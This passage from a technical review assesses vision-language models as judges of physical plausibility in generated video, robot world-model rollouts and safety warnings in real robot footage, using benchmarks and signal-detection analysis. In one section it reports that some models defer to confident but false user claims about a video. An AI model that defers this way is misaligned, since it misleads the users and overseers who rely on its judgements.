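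A probe's failure is equally hard to interpret. A linear probe classified 47.5% of the matched pairs correctly from V-JEPA's vectors, while an attentive probe classified 95.0% correctly from the same model. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that most of the information was missing. The same doubt applies to the chance scores on IntPhys 2 and to the weak camera-motion signal.

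Newer models can still lose visual information between input and answer. *CueClash* (November 2026) studied depth in still pictures. In the two models it probed, the language model's internal activity contained far more information about depth than the maps the models drew did.

### Assuming that the footage is real

Because VLMs learn mostly from real footage, a model might describe what usually happens instead of what the clip shows. In Sethuraman and colleagues' study, one model described a candle melting normally when the video was played in reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of the spatial anomalies in the study's edited clips, such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of the temporal ones, such as shuffled frames.

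Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested the assumption directly in *PhyDetEx*. They showed several VLMs 535 AI-generated clips from *Impossible Videos* that break physical laws, along with 650 real videos, and asked whether the motion in each matched the real world. They worded the prompt in three ways: without mentioning the video's source, with a note that AI might have generated it, and with a statement that AI had generated it.

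The wording strongly affected InternVL2.5-26B. It flagged 65.2% of impossible clips with no hint, 81.9% with the weak hint and 90.5% with the strong one, but the share of real clips it accepted fell from 78.0% to 60.2% and then 51.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed much less, from 51.2% to 56.1% on impossible clips and from 88.5% to 87.1% on real ones.

Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs have a latent understanding of physics but rarely apply it because they presume that a video is real. The models' explanations also improved with the hints, but a model that flags more clips has more chances to describe what is wrong with them. The strong hint was also false for every real clip, so a model that defers to the user would be more likely to flag those too. Sethuraman and colleagues found that many VLMs do defer to users in this way. Qwen3-VL-235B rejected only 41.0% of confident but false claims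 about a video, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%.

Newer models differ in whether they lean towards "real". *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 68% of real photographs as AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted 98.5% of them as real. The models were judging faces, not physics, but the result suggests that developers should measure a model's default assumption rather than presume it.

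### A lower threshold or better discrimination?

A hint can help a judge catch more violations without making it better at telling flawed clips from sound ones. Suppose the judge gives each clip a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. A hint that only lowers the threshold catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. Better discrimination moves the scores of flawed and sound clips further apart, so the judge can catch more violations without extra false alarms.

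Signal-detection theory measures the two effects separately. Let H be the share of flawed clips that the judge flags and F the share of sound clips that it flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, and c measures the threshold, which is lower for a judge that flags more readily. On a balanced test, a d′ of 0 corresponds to 50% accuracy, 1 to 69% and 2 to 84%, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which applies both measures to VLMs.

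Two judges can have the same d′ but say "yes" at very different rates. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) used videos that either included or left out a moment of contact. Gemini 2.5 Pro said "yes" to 83% of the complete videos and 67% of the incomplete ones. Qwen2.5-72B said "yes" to 57% and 37%. Both had a d′ of 0.51, so Gemini's higher detection rate came entirely from its greater tendency to say "yes".

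The same calculation separates the effects of Wang and colleagues' hints. The table also includes PhyDetEx, the judge they trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last three columns follow from the two rates.

| Model and hint | Impossible clips flagged | Real clips accepted | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, none | 65.2% | 78.0% | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, "may be generated" | 81.9% | 60.2% | 0.42 | 1.17 | −0.33 |
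| InternVL2.5-26B, "is generated" | 90.5% | 51.5% | 0.42 | 1.35 | −0.64 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, none | 52.3% | 76.9% | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, "may be generated" | 69.4% | 74.8% | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.08 |
| InternVL2.5-8B, "is generated" | 87.3% | 48.3% | 0.36 | 1.10 | −0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 53.1% | 73.9% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, "is generated" | 64.9% | 69.9% | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
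| PhyDetEx, none | 86.4% | 87.1% | 0.74 | 2.23 | 0.02 |

For InternVL2.5-26B, the weak hint only lowered the threshold for reporting a violation. The strong hint lowered it further and raised d′ a little, but J did not rise, and the small gain in d′ depends on the assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve. The weak hint did improve the smaller InternVL's discrimination. The model caught 17 points more violations, while its accuracy on real clips fell by two points. The strong hint then mostly added false alarms. Assuming that clips are realistic therefore explains part of why these models miss violations, but even the best of them remained far from reliable when that assumption was removed.

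With the strong hint, InternVL2.5-26B would wrongly flag almost half of the sound clips, which would make it useless for stopping a robot.

### What fine-tuning changed

The training set for PhyDetEx contains 2,588 pairs. Wang and colleagues took real videos with clear physical interactions and had a language model rewrite each caption so that the event became impossible and everything else stayed the same. The video generator HunyuanVideo made a clip from each new caption. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told that the clips were generated, removed those that did not show the intended violation. The researchers then trained a small set of added parameters in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give a verdict and an explanation for each clip.

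Training improved the model's ability to tell violations from real videos, rather than just shifting its threshold for flagging a violation. On the clips from *Impossible Videos*, PhyDetEx caught more violations than the original model and also accepted more real videos.

However, every physically sound clip in the training pairs was real and every flawed one was generated, so PhyDetEx could have learned to recognise generated footage. That shortcut would help less on the researchers' own test set, where 102 of the 250 sound clips are generated and 148 are real. The set also has 250 flawed clips, which three generators produced from ordinary prompts. Training raised the share of flawed clips flagged from 57.2% to 75.6% and the share of sound clips accepted from 86.4% to 89.2%. J rose by 0.21, from 0.44 to 0.65, compared with a gain of at least 0.39 on *Impossible Videos*.

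A judge that flagged all generated footage would score a J of 0.59 on this set. But PhyDetEx wrongly flagged only 27 physically sound clips, so it must have accepted at least 75 of the 102 sound clips that were generated, all of which such a judge would have rejected. Picture quality may still have helped PhyDetEx, because Wang and colleagues chose high-quality generations for the sound clips, whereas 195 of the 250 flawed clips came from a small generator, Wan2.1-1.3B.

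The mix of training data also strongly affected the threshold. A version trained only on flawed clips flagged everything, while one trained with unpaired videos in place of some of the pairs flagged just 2.4% of impossible clips. Wang and colleagues' main measure, an F1 score, partly hides such failures because it uses "plausible" as the positive class. On their test set, a judge that accepted every clip would score 66.7. MiniCPM-V 4.5, which caught only 10.4% of the violations, scored 68.0, and PhyDetEx scored 83.5.

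The explanations also improved, with their average score on the new test set rising from 1.66 to 4.24 out of 5, as graded by another language model. Some were still wrong. In one clip, a boat stays still in a strong current, and PhyDetEx flagged the clip but described the boat as moving upstream.

### Can video alone teach physics?

PhyDetEx learned from labelled violations, which ordinary video does not provide. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) suggest a more basic problem, that video alone may not be enough to teach a model physics. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children, to test whether a child's view teaches physics better than internet video does. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. A V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video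 scored 52%, and another V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours scored 54%.

Since neither the amount nor the kind of video made much difference, Su and colleagues propose adding data on movement and action. Children push, drop and grasp things, and may learn by comparing what they do with what they see. The experiment did not include such data, so it does not show that adding it would help. The training set was also small, at 472 hours, which is about what a child awake for 12 hours a day sees in 40 days.

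Other evidence suggests that models learn more from video than these scores indicate. Punzo and colleagues cite 2025 work by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, who concluded that models develop some intuitive physics when they learn from natural video without labels. Su and colleagues found that surprise followed nearly the same course in the possible and impossible versions of the clips they examined, but when Punzo and colleagues put an attentive probe on a larger V-JEPA 2, the probe ranked all four clips correctly in about 66% of IntPhys 2 scenes. The probe learned from 604 labelled IntPhys 2 clips, however, so its success shows that visual training produced useful features, not that the model already treated impossible events as impossible.

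Interaction may not fill the gap either, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found no clear advantage from trial and error in their block-tower experiments.

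## Checking generated videos of robot manipulation

Robot developers use generated video in place of runs on real robots, so they can draw wrong conclusions about what a robot can do if a judge misses a violation.

### Why developers use generated rollouts

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 test runs took 100 hours of human work. Someone has to watch the robot and put the objects back after each run, and the starting positions are never exactly the same.

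A robot world model can stand in for the robot and its surroundings. The policy receives a starting image and chooses an action. The world model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy chooses its next action from that view. This repeats until the rollout ends, and then a person or a VLM judges how well the policy did. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies through 4,186 such rollouts in about 100 hours of computing time on an H100 GPU.

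Generated video can also add to scarce training data. In *WorldArena* (2026), Shang, Li and colleagues use a world model to generate a video from a first frame and an instruction, and a second model to estimate the robot actions that would produce the movement. They then train a policy on these video-action pairs as if the data came from a real robot.

### How a false success arises

If a policy closes the gripper a centimetre to the left of a glass, the world model may still generate the glass rising with the arm, because that is what usually follows when a gripper closes near a glass. The rollout then shows a false success, meaning that the task is completed in the video but would have failed in reality.

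Some false successes leave visible evidence. In one clip from the *RoboGaze* benchmark, a gripper closes through the rim of a glass instead of around it, and the glass then moves with the gripper without touching it. The evidence may be gone by the end of the clip. *Ego2Act* (Irawan, Parlambang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated video in which a person has to put a light bulb into a closed bin, and the hand lowers the bulb straight through the lid. The bulb ends up in the bin as instructed, so a judge that checked only the last frame would pass the clip.

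Other false successes look normal. A video of the gripper closing around the glass and lifting it does not show how slippery the glass is or how firmly the gripper holds it. A real glass might slip out, even though every frame of the generated clip is physically possible. No judge can detect this kind of false success without information about the object and the grip, or the result of a real run.

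World models produce false failures too. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a policy picks up the right object, but the object disappears before the robot can put it down. A judge that only passes or fails the rollout would count the world model's error as a policy failure.

### How RoboGaze works

RoboGaze divides the assessment of a clip into smaller questions and checks the answers before reporting them. It needs no training, and the same VLM does every step with a different prompt.

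To build context, the VLM first turns the instruction into a list of subtasks, each with the objects involved and the state that would count as completion. It also lists the objects and robot parts in the first frame and their positions. It then goes through the video in four-second windows, normally with 16 frames each, and describes what the robot does in each window. The software joins windows that belong to the same subtask into one segment. If the robot has to put a glass on a tray, one segment might cover the grasp and another the placement.

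A routing step then picks at most three of six specialists for each segment. The specialists are separate prompts that check task progress, agreement with the instruction, objects and scene, the robot's body, physical plausibility and visual quality. Each specialist looks for five types of failure. For physical plausibility, these are objects that jump to a new position, float, pass through other solids or move with the robot without a visible grasp, and any other impossible motion. The specialist gives each suspected failure a time, an explanation, a severity from 1 to 5 and a confidence score.

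A critic then compares each suspected failure with the video segment and accepts it, rejects it or merges it with another report of the same event. For example, it should reject a report that a cup has vanished if the robot's arm is hiding the cup. It accepts a failure only if its own confidence is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested this system on 914 clips from five generators, lasting from 4.9 to 148.9 seconds. Two trained annotators labelled each clip independently, and a senior annotator combined their labels. They found 1,847 failures in 704 clips and none in the other 210. These failures include unfinished tasks and blurred pictures, and only 379 of them concern physical plausibility.

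### What the checks improve

The table gives averages over eight VLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers accessed in April 2026. GLiDE is an earlier system for finding video game glitches, and the researchers gave it RoboGaze's list of failure types. The human scores come from 180 of the clips.

| | Description F1 | Sound clips left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
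| Step-by-step prompting | 23.5 | 17% |
| GLiDE with the failure list | 46.0 | 68% |
| RoboGaze | 57.3 | 85% |
| RoboGaze, Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 66.4 | 91% |
| People | 74.6 | 93% |

With step-by-step prompting, the VLMs reported failures in most of the clips that had none. They made the opposite error in *Physion-Eval*, where they passed most of the flawed clips. The different questions probably explain much of this contrast. *Physion-Eval* asked whether a clip looked realistic, while a prompt that asks for a list of failures encourages a model to report some.

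Tests with one of the eight models, Gemma4-31B, show which parts of RoboGaze matter. Severe failures are those the annotators rated 4 or 5, such as an impossible event that invalidates the whole task.

| Gemma4-31B | Description F1 | Severe failures found | Sound clips left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 21.8 | 68% | 11% |
| One prompt with the full context and failure list | 39.3 | 79% | 58% |
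| RoboGaze without the critic | 44.1 | 94% | 21% |
| RoboGaze | 57.3 | 91% | 86% |

A better prompt alone made a large difference. Combining nine answers to that prompt by majority vote raised F1 only to 43.4, so RoboGaze's lead does not come just from using more computation.

The critic greatly reduces false alarms but also rejects some real failures. Without it, RoboGaze would find about 17 more of the 558 severe failures but flag about 137 more of the 210 sound clips, or about eight extra false alarms for each extra severe failure found.

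Whether this is a good trade depends on the job. Someone selecting training data can discard every flagged clip and generate replacements. Without the critic, they would need almost five sound clips for each one they kept, compared with about 1.2 with it. They might accept the higher number if new clips were easy to generate and a bad clip could do serious damage. If a person has to review every flag, the critic saves much more work. Developers can also adjust the confidence threshold to strike a balance between the two.

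RoboGaze is weakest at judging physical plausibility, the ability an overseer of physical consistency most needs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, its F1 for physical plausibility on the 180 clips was 54.8, compared with 70.1 for people. For task progress, it scored 76.4, almost equal to the human 77.9. The annotators also agreed less often about physical failures than about task progress. Some of these disagreements, such as whether a gripper touches a cup, may be impossible to settle from ordinary video.

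The four-second windows help most with long clips. When the researchers sampled 16 frames evenly from the whole video, 68% of the failures in clips over 40 seconds fell entirely between frames. RoboGaze's lead over GLiDE grew from 10.2 F1 points on clips of up to 15 seconds to 16.6 on clips over 80 seconds. But the extra checks make RoboGaze slower and more expensive. With Gemma, it took about two and a half minutes per clip, compared with 27 seconds for step-by-step prompting, and cost about 20 cents instead of 4.

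### Selecting usable demonstrations

In a separate experiment, the researchers used RoboGaze to choose clips that might serve as robot demonstrations. They generated six videos for each of 40 combinations of scene and task, and people who did not know the judges' scores found about half of the clips usable. Each judge ranked the clips, again with Gemma as the VLM where the method needed one, and the researchers kept the top half.

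| Judge | Usable clips in the half kept | Severe failures in the half kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49% | 20% |
| VideoScore2 | 65% | 14% |
| GLiDE with the failure list | 71% | 11% |
| RoboGaze | 80% | 5% |

Of the 120 clips RoboGaze would keep, about 96 would therefore be usable. This is a clear improvement on random choice, but about a fifth of them would still be unusable. "Usable" here refers only to how the clips look. The experiment did not test whether a robot could carry out the movements or whether a policy would learn more from the selected clips.

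### Properties that a frame does not show

A video can be physically possible but wrong for the objects it is supposed to show. *PhysicsLens* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated videos reflect an object's hidden property when the prompt states it, and whether VLMs can tell if they do.

The researchers took 80 starting frames from public robot datasets and wrote a prompt for each. For 30 of the frames, they wrote a second prompt with the same task but an unexpected property. For example, one prompt had a robot pour tea as thick as molasses from an ordinary teapot. Others changed the surface a robot had to wipe, the elasticity of an object or the weight of something it had to push. Four video generators each made one clip per prompt. One attempt produced no usable video, which left 439 clips, 119 of them from prompts with an unexpected property.

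People rated the physical plausibility of every clip from 1 to 4. For the 119 clips, they also rated how well the outcome reflected the stated property. In the table, a rating of 3 or 4 counts as a yes.

| | Followed the property | Ignored the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 13 | 34 | 47 |
| Implausible | 15 | 57 | 72 |

Of the 47 clips that looked plausible, 34 (72%) ignored the stated property. In one clip generated by Wan 2.2, the thick tea poured like water, yet the clip received the top rating for plausibility. If such a video were used to test a policy, a robot that tipped the teapot for two seconds might appear to fill the cup, although real molasses would hardly have begun to flow.

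The 72% depends heavily on one generator, MAGI 4.5B Distill, which made 21 of the 34 clips. MAGI completed the task in only 6.7% of its clips with an unexpected property, and its robots often barely moved. A clip in which the robot barely moves can't show how heavy or sticky an object is. Without MAGI, half of the plausible clips (13 of 26) still ignored the property.

A clip could also follow the property and still be physically wrong. In another Wan 2.2 clip, a very heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed in place, but the robot's hand passed through it.

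### Asking about specific errors

Milkey and colleagues then tested ten VLMs with downloadable weights as judges, giving each model eight frames per clip. They first asked a general question about physical plausibility. They then asked whether objects passed through one another, vanished, floated, changed shape impossibly or moved without contact. In this second prompt, they also told the model to ignore task success and the amount of movement. Finally, they asked whether the clip followed the stated property. The table gives the AUC for four of the models. The first two columns cover the 320 clips with ordinary prompts, and the last covers the 119 with an unexpected property.

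| | General question | Specific errors | Hidden property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The specific question helped eight of the ten models. Qwen's AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.75, which reflects better discrimination because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Part of the gain may come from the instruction to ignore task success, since a model could otherwise mark down a clip because the robot failed. On VideoPhy-2, an existing set of generated videos, Qwen also improved from 0.645 to 0.720.

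Qwen's AUC for hidden properties was much lower, at 0.57, even though the prompt included both the property and the expected outcome. Qwen only had to check whether the tea in the video behaved as the prompt described, not predict how thick tea should behave.

The researchers also combined the VLMs' answers with measurements of motion in the video. This raised the average AUC for hidden properties from 0.57 to 0.70, but the measurements alone reached 0.69, and giving every clip the average human rating for its generator reached 0.68. The measurements may therefore have helped mainly by telling generators apart, for example by detecting MAGI's still robots, rather than by revealing whether a particular liquid was thick.

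None of the ten models was a leading proprietary system, so the newest VLMs may do better on both questions.

### Ranking generators and scoring single clips

*Ego2Act* shows how a judge can be useful for comparing generators but unreliable on single clips. Its videos show human hands from the person's own viewpoint rather than robots, but the tasks are similar, such as packing a toothbrush or pouring milk. Six generators each made three videos for each of 110 tasks. The researchers added 660 recordings of people, half of them successful attempts and half failures.

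The judge, which uses Gemini 3.7 Flash, divides each task into subgoals and checks each one with a series of questions. The task questions cover whether the hand starts the right action, carries it out and reaches the intended result. The physics questions cover whether objects keep their identity, whether something visible causes each movement, whether the contact is possible and whether the result stays stable. The judge stops at the first "no", so a clip gets no credit for a stable result if the object appeared from nowhere. The final score is √(T × P), where T is the task score and P the physics score, each out of 100. A clip with 81 for the task and 36 for physics would score 54.

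Three people used the same questions to score videos from 25 of the tasks. The table compares the average final scores for the generated videos in that set.

| Generator | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 64.3 | 88.0 | +23.7 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 59.6 | 76.7 | +17.1 |
| MiniMax H3 | 55.3 | 70.7 | +15.4 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | 49.9 | 72.9 | +23.0 |
| Wan 2.7 | 44.3 | 68.6 | +24.3 |
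| Cosmos 3 | 4.0 | 14.4 | +10.4 |

The judge ranked the generators almost as people did, swapping only MiniMax and Grok. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.94 (1 means the same order). Cosmos 3 was so far behind that almost any judge should put it last, but the correlation for the other five would still be 0.90.

The judge overrated every generator, but by different amounts. Its scores were 23 points too high for Grok and 15 too high for MiniMax, so it ranked the two in the wrong order. Evaluating more videos would not correct this bias.

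Averaging does reduce random variation. Irawan and colleagues ran the judge twice on 354 videos. Between runs, a single video's final score varied by about 10 points (one standard deviation) and its physics score by about 16. An average final score over 330 videos would vary by less than one point. But if two clips had long-run average scores 10 points apart, a single run would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, assuming the variation follows a bell curve.

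The judge also missed brief events. The researchers took 30 successful recordings of real people and edited the busiest part of each in three ways: they deleted 1.5 seconds, swapped two neighbouring 1.5-second segments, or overlaid a faint earlier frame so that objects appeared twice. The judge lowered the physics score for 7% of the deletions, 10% of the swaps and 55% of the overlays. It lowered none of the scores when it rated the unedited videos again.

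The judge's physics check starts with 24 evenly spaced frames, so a 1.5-second deletion can look like an ordinary gap between two of them. The judge can inspect part of the video more closely, but it seldom chose the right part. When it inspected the section with doubled objects, it detected them in 10 of 13 videos. A false success that depends on a brief jump, such as a cup moving into the gripper between two frames, could easily pass the check.

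### Agreement with human raters

The judge in *GigaWorld-1* is unusual because its human reference scores take account of what happened on a real robot. Annotators compared rollouts with real runs and scored them from 0 to 3:

- 3: the rollout has the same outcome as the real run, and the video is accurate.
- 2: the outcome is the same, but the video has visible flaws.
- 1: the outcome is different, but the video looks good.
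- 0: the outcome is different and the video is badly distorted.

A false success scores 1, however realistic it looks. The rollouts came from entries by more than 100 teams in a 2026 competition and covered eight kinds of task.

Ma and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to predict these scores. It matched the human score exactly on 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one point on 99.2%. The 99.2% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a single point on this scale can separate a correct outcome from a wrong one. The reported error and agreement statistics also imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of only about half a point, which makes exact matches easier.

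The judge receives the rollout, shown from three camera views, and a prompt about the task. As described, its input does not include the recording of the real run, so it has to estimate from the generated video whether the real run had the same outcome. It may have learned which visible flaws tend to accompany a wrong outcome. That would not help it detect a false success that looks normal, and it might not work for a new world model with different flaws.

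A version of Qwen3-VL without this training did much worse on physics. Ma and colleagues asked it to rate contact, force, friction and inertia, then compared its average rating for each competition entry with the entry's human score. The correlation was −0.11, whereas the same family of models reached 0.84 on following the instruction and 0.86 on perspective. Averaging over many clips cannot fix a score that is almost unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. But the human score also depends on the task outcome, so even a perfect physics rating would not match it exactly.

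### Agreement with real robots

Jeon and colleagues compared their rollouts with RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on real robots. They started each rollout from the first frames of a real RoboArena run and had GPT-4o score progress on the task from 0 to 5, so a policy could get credit for what it did before the world model made an error. They told GPT-4o to look for such errors in the view from the robot's wrist, where they are easiest to see, and to judge progress from the two fixed cameras.

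The eight policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their results on real robots, and the rank correlation was 0.970. When the judge only passed or failed each rollout, the rank correlation was 0.922. With eight policies, that difference amounts to about two more swaps between adjacent policies in the ranking, so it is modest evidence that the 0-to-5 scale works better than pass/fail.

GPT-4o scored close to chance on IntPhys 2, yet it ranked these policies very well. Ranking policies mainly requires a judge to recognise whether a robot chose the right object and made progress. One policy, for example, picked the wrong object both in the world model and on the real robot. A judge can detect that error without determining whether the grasp was physically possible.

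A high correlation between averages can also hide many false successes. Suppose a world model turns half of all failed attempts into apparent successes, whichever policy it is testing, and the judge accepts them all.

| Policy | Success on a real robot | Success in rollouts | Share of apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 11% |
| B | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 67% |

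The correlation between the two success rates is exactly 1, because each rollout rate equals 50% plus half the real rate. The rollouts rank the policies perfectly, but policy C's rollout success rate is three times its real rate, and two-thirds of its apparent successes would be bad training examples. The eight real policies in *RoboWorld* may not follow this pattern, but a correlation alone cannot rule it out.

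Shang and colleagues make a similar comparison in *WorldArena*, with a physics simulator in place of real robots. A VLM decides whether each rollout succeeded, and they compare the success rates with those in the simulator. They treat a low correlation as a sign that the world model predicts the consequences of actions badly, but it could also come from a VLM that misjudges good rollouts. People could label the same rollouts to show how much of the mismatch comes from the VLM. To count the false successes, researchers would also need to run the same actions from the same starting position on a real robot and compare the outcomes one by one.

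## Recognising unsafe interactions in real robot video

An unedited recording of a real robot cannot contain a physical violation. If a cup seems to vanish, the robot's arm may be hiding it, it may have fallen below the edge of the table, the camera may have dropped frames, or the judge may have misread the scene. A judge that flags the clip as impossible is either wrong or, at best, has detected a fault in the recording.

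A judge that checks only for physically impossible events can miss harmful ones. When a gripper squeezes a paper cup too hard, the cup crumples as it should, so the judge would be right to pass the clip. A model that is good at spotting physical violations may therefore not be good at spotting hazards.

Both tasks depend on some of the same perception. A judge has to distinguish contact from overlap in the picture, whether it is checking that a generated cup moved only after the gripper touched it or that a real arm missed a glass. It also has to see whether a plate pushed over the edge of a table still has enough support, and whether a person and a robot are on course to collide. A model that misjudges contact, support and motion will do badly at both tasks. To recognise unsafe interactions, it must also know what counts as harm, which varies with the situation. For example, a robot may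 be allowed to touch a milk carton in one task and instructed to avoid it in another.

### Before, during and after the harm

An overseer can recognise harm afterwards, detect it as it happens, or predict it.

| | Time available | What the judge can see | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm afterwards | Minutes or hours | The whole recording, perhaps from several cameras | A reviewer's time or a discarded recording |
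| Detecting harm as it happens | A fraction of a second | The frames so far, from the robot's own cameras or fixed ones | An unnecessary stop |
| Predicting harm | Short enough to leave time to react and brake | The frames so far, none of which shows the harm | An unnecessary stop or slowdown |

Harm is often easiest to recognise afterwards because it leaves traces, such as a puddle or an overturned bottle. At the moment of contact, the arm may block the outside camera's view, and a wrist camera may show the gripper but not the elbow.

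Predicting an unsafe interaction depends on signs that come before it, such as a shrinking gap between the robot and a person. False alarms are also harder to count. If a robot slows down after a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented an accident. Tests on recordings avoid this problem because the robot cannot respond to the warning, but this also means they cannot show whether the warning would have helped.

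### Early warnings in real navigation footage

Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues tested whether VLMs can warn of danger before a mobile robot gets into it (*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, November 2026). They used 25 recordings of real robots, with 34,912 labelled frames. Fifteen recordings show a robot moving among people indoors, three show an indoor robot made by PAL Robotics, and seven show a robot in outdoor crowds.

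Each frame was labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, based on contact sensors and the distance to the nearest person or obstacle. The limit for "unsafe" ranged from 0.35 to 0.6 metres, depending on the set of recordings, and the limit for "potentially unsafe" was 0.8 or 1.2 metres. A robot 0.55 metres from a pedestrian therefore counted as unsafe in the first indoor set but only potentially unsafe in the outdoor one. About 72% of all frames were safe, 24% potentially unsafe and 4% unsafe.

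The researchers tested the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision without extra training. Each model received 2 to 32 consecutive frames, ending with the current one. In half the setups, it also received the robot's motion data and readings from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. The prompt described the three classes in words but did not give the distance limits.

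Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy, at 73.4%, but a judge that called every frame safe would have scored 71.6%. No model in any setup recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur and blocked views may make the moment of near-contact hard to classify. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the recognition rate stayed this low even when the prompt included the distance to obstacles.

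The models may have used a different threshold for "unsafe" than the test did. The prompt reserved "unsafe" for contact, extreme closeness or a collision that the robot could no longer avoid. A model could reasonably classify a gap of half a metre as "potentially unsafe", but the test would count that answer as a miss, just as it would count "safe".

Farooq and colleagues therefore also treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and checked how long before each of 86 unsafe events it came. A useful warning has to leave time for the robot to react and stop:

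T_required = T_reaction + T_brake + T_margin

The braking time, T_brake, is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration, and T_margin is a safety margin. For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and slowing by 1 metre per second every second takes one second to stop. With half a second to react and a half-second margin, it needs two seconds' warning.

The researchers also limited how early a warning could come, so that a model could not get credit for warning long before any danger. The most generous limit, which the table uses, allowed warnings up to five seconds earlier than necessary. In the example, the warning would have to come between two and seven seconds before the event.

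| Model and input | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 frames | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 frames | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| InternVL, 30 frames and sensor readings | 17 | 51 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

When given six frames, InternVL warned before 84 of the 86 events, but only 18 of those warnings came at a useful time. When the allowance was one second instead of five, no setup gave more than nine useful warnings.

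Warning before nearly every event is also weak evidence that a model can recognise danger, because a judge that called every frame potentially unsafe would do the same. With six frames, InternVL classified 54.3% of all frames correctly. Even if it got every potentially unsafe and unsafe frame wrong, it must have raised a warning on at least 24% of the safe ones. Some of these warnings may have been early signs of a real event, but a robot that slowed down for all of them would often do so unnecessarily.

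The models' confidence was not always a good guide to which warnings to trust. Qwen2.5-VL was generally more confident when it was right. With six frames, InternVL's confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy, and with 26 or more frames and no sensor readings, it was more confident when wrong.

These models were small, and at least Qwen2.5-VL was well behind the best VLMs of late 2026, so the results do not show what a leading VLM could do. The test's labels also come largely from distances, so a simple program that applied the same limits to the same sensor readings would classify almost every frame correctly. A VLM would be more useful for hazards that distance does not capture, such as a robot carrying a pan of hot oil past a child.

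### Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on simulated manipulation

Distance is a reasonable measure of danger for a robot driving through a crowd, but a robot arm has to get close to objects to do its work. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested whether eleven VLMs can detect when an arm has disturbed something it was supposed to avoid. One of them was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a VLM for robots introduced in April 2026 (Graesser and Xu, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*).

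This test, published in August 2026, uses only simulated footage. Tabbara and colleagues knew of no existing manipulation dataset with enough information to label individual frames or short clips reliably, so they generated 5,000 runs in which an arm moved groceries and bowls around a tabletop with a wine bottle, a milk carton and a black book in the way. The policy controlling the arm had no information about which of these to avoid, and 88.6% of the runs contained at least one violation.

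Each question to a VLM named one or two objects to avoid. A frame counted as a failure if the arm, or anything it was holding or pushing, touched one of those objects, or if one of those objects had toppled. Touching any other object was allowed. The simulator's records determined whether there was contact.

"Failure" therefore means violating an instruction, whether or not this causes harm. Brushing against a book counts even if the book is undamaged, but crushing a carton that the instruction did not mention would not.

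The VLMs saw each moment from an outside camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. They did three tasks:

- Decide whether a single image shows a failure. Half of the 500 images did.
- Choose the safer of two images, in 500 pairs.
- Decide whether any image in a window of ten consecutive frames shows a failure. There were 276 windows, each covering about a second.

| | Failures caught, single image | Safe images passed | Pairs correct | Failures caught, ten frames | Safe windows passed |
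|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% | 57.8% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% | 65.2% | 36.0% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 5.8% | 95.4% |

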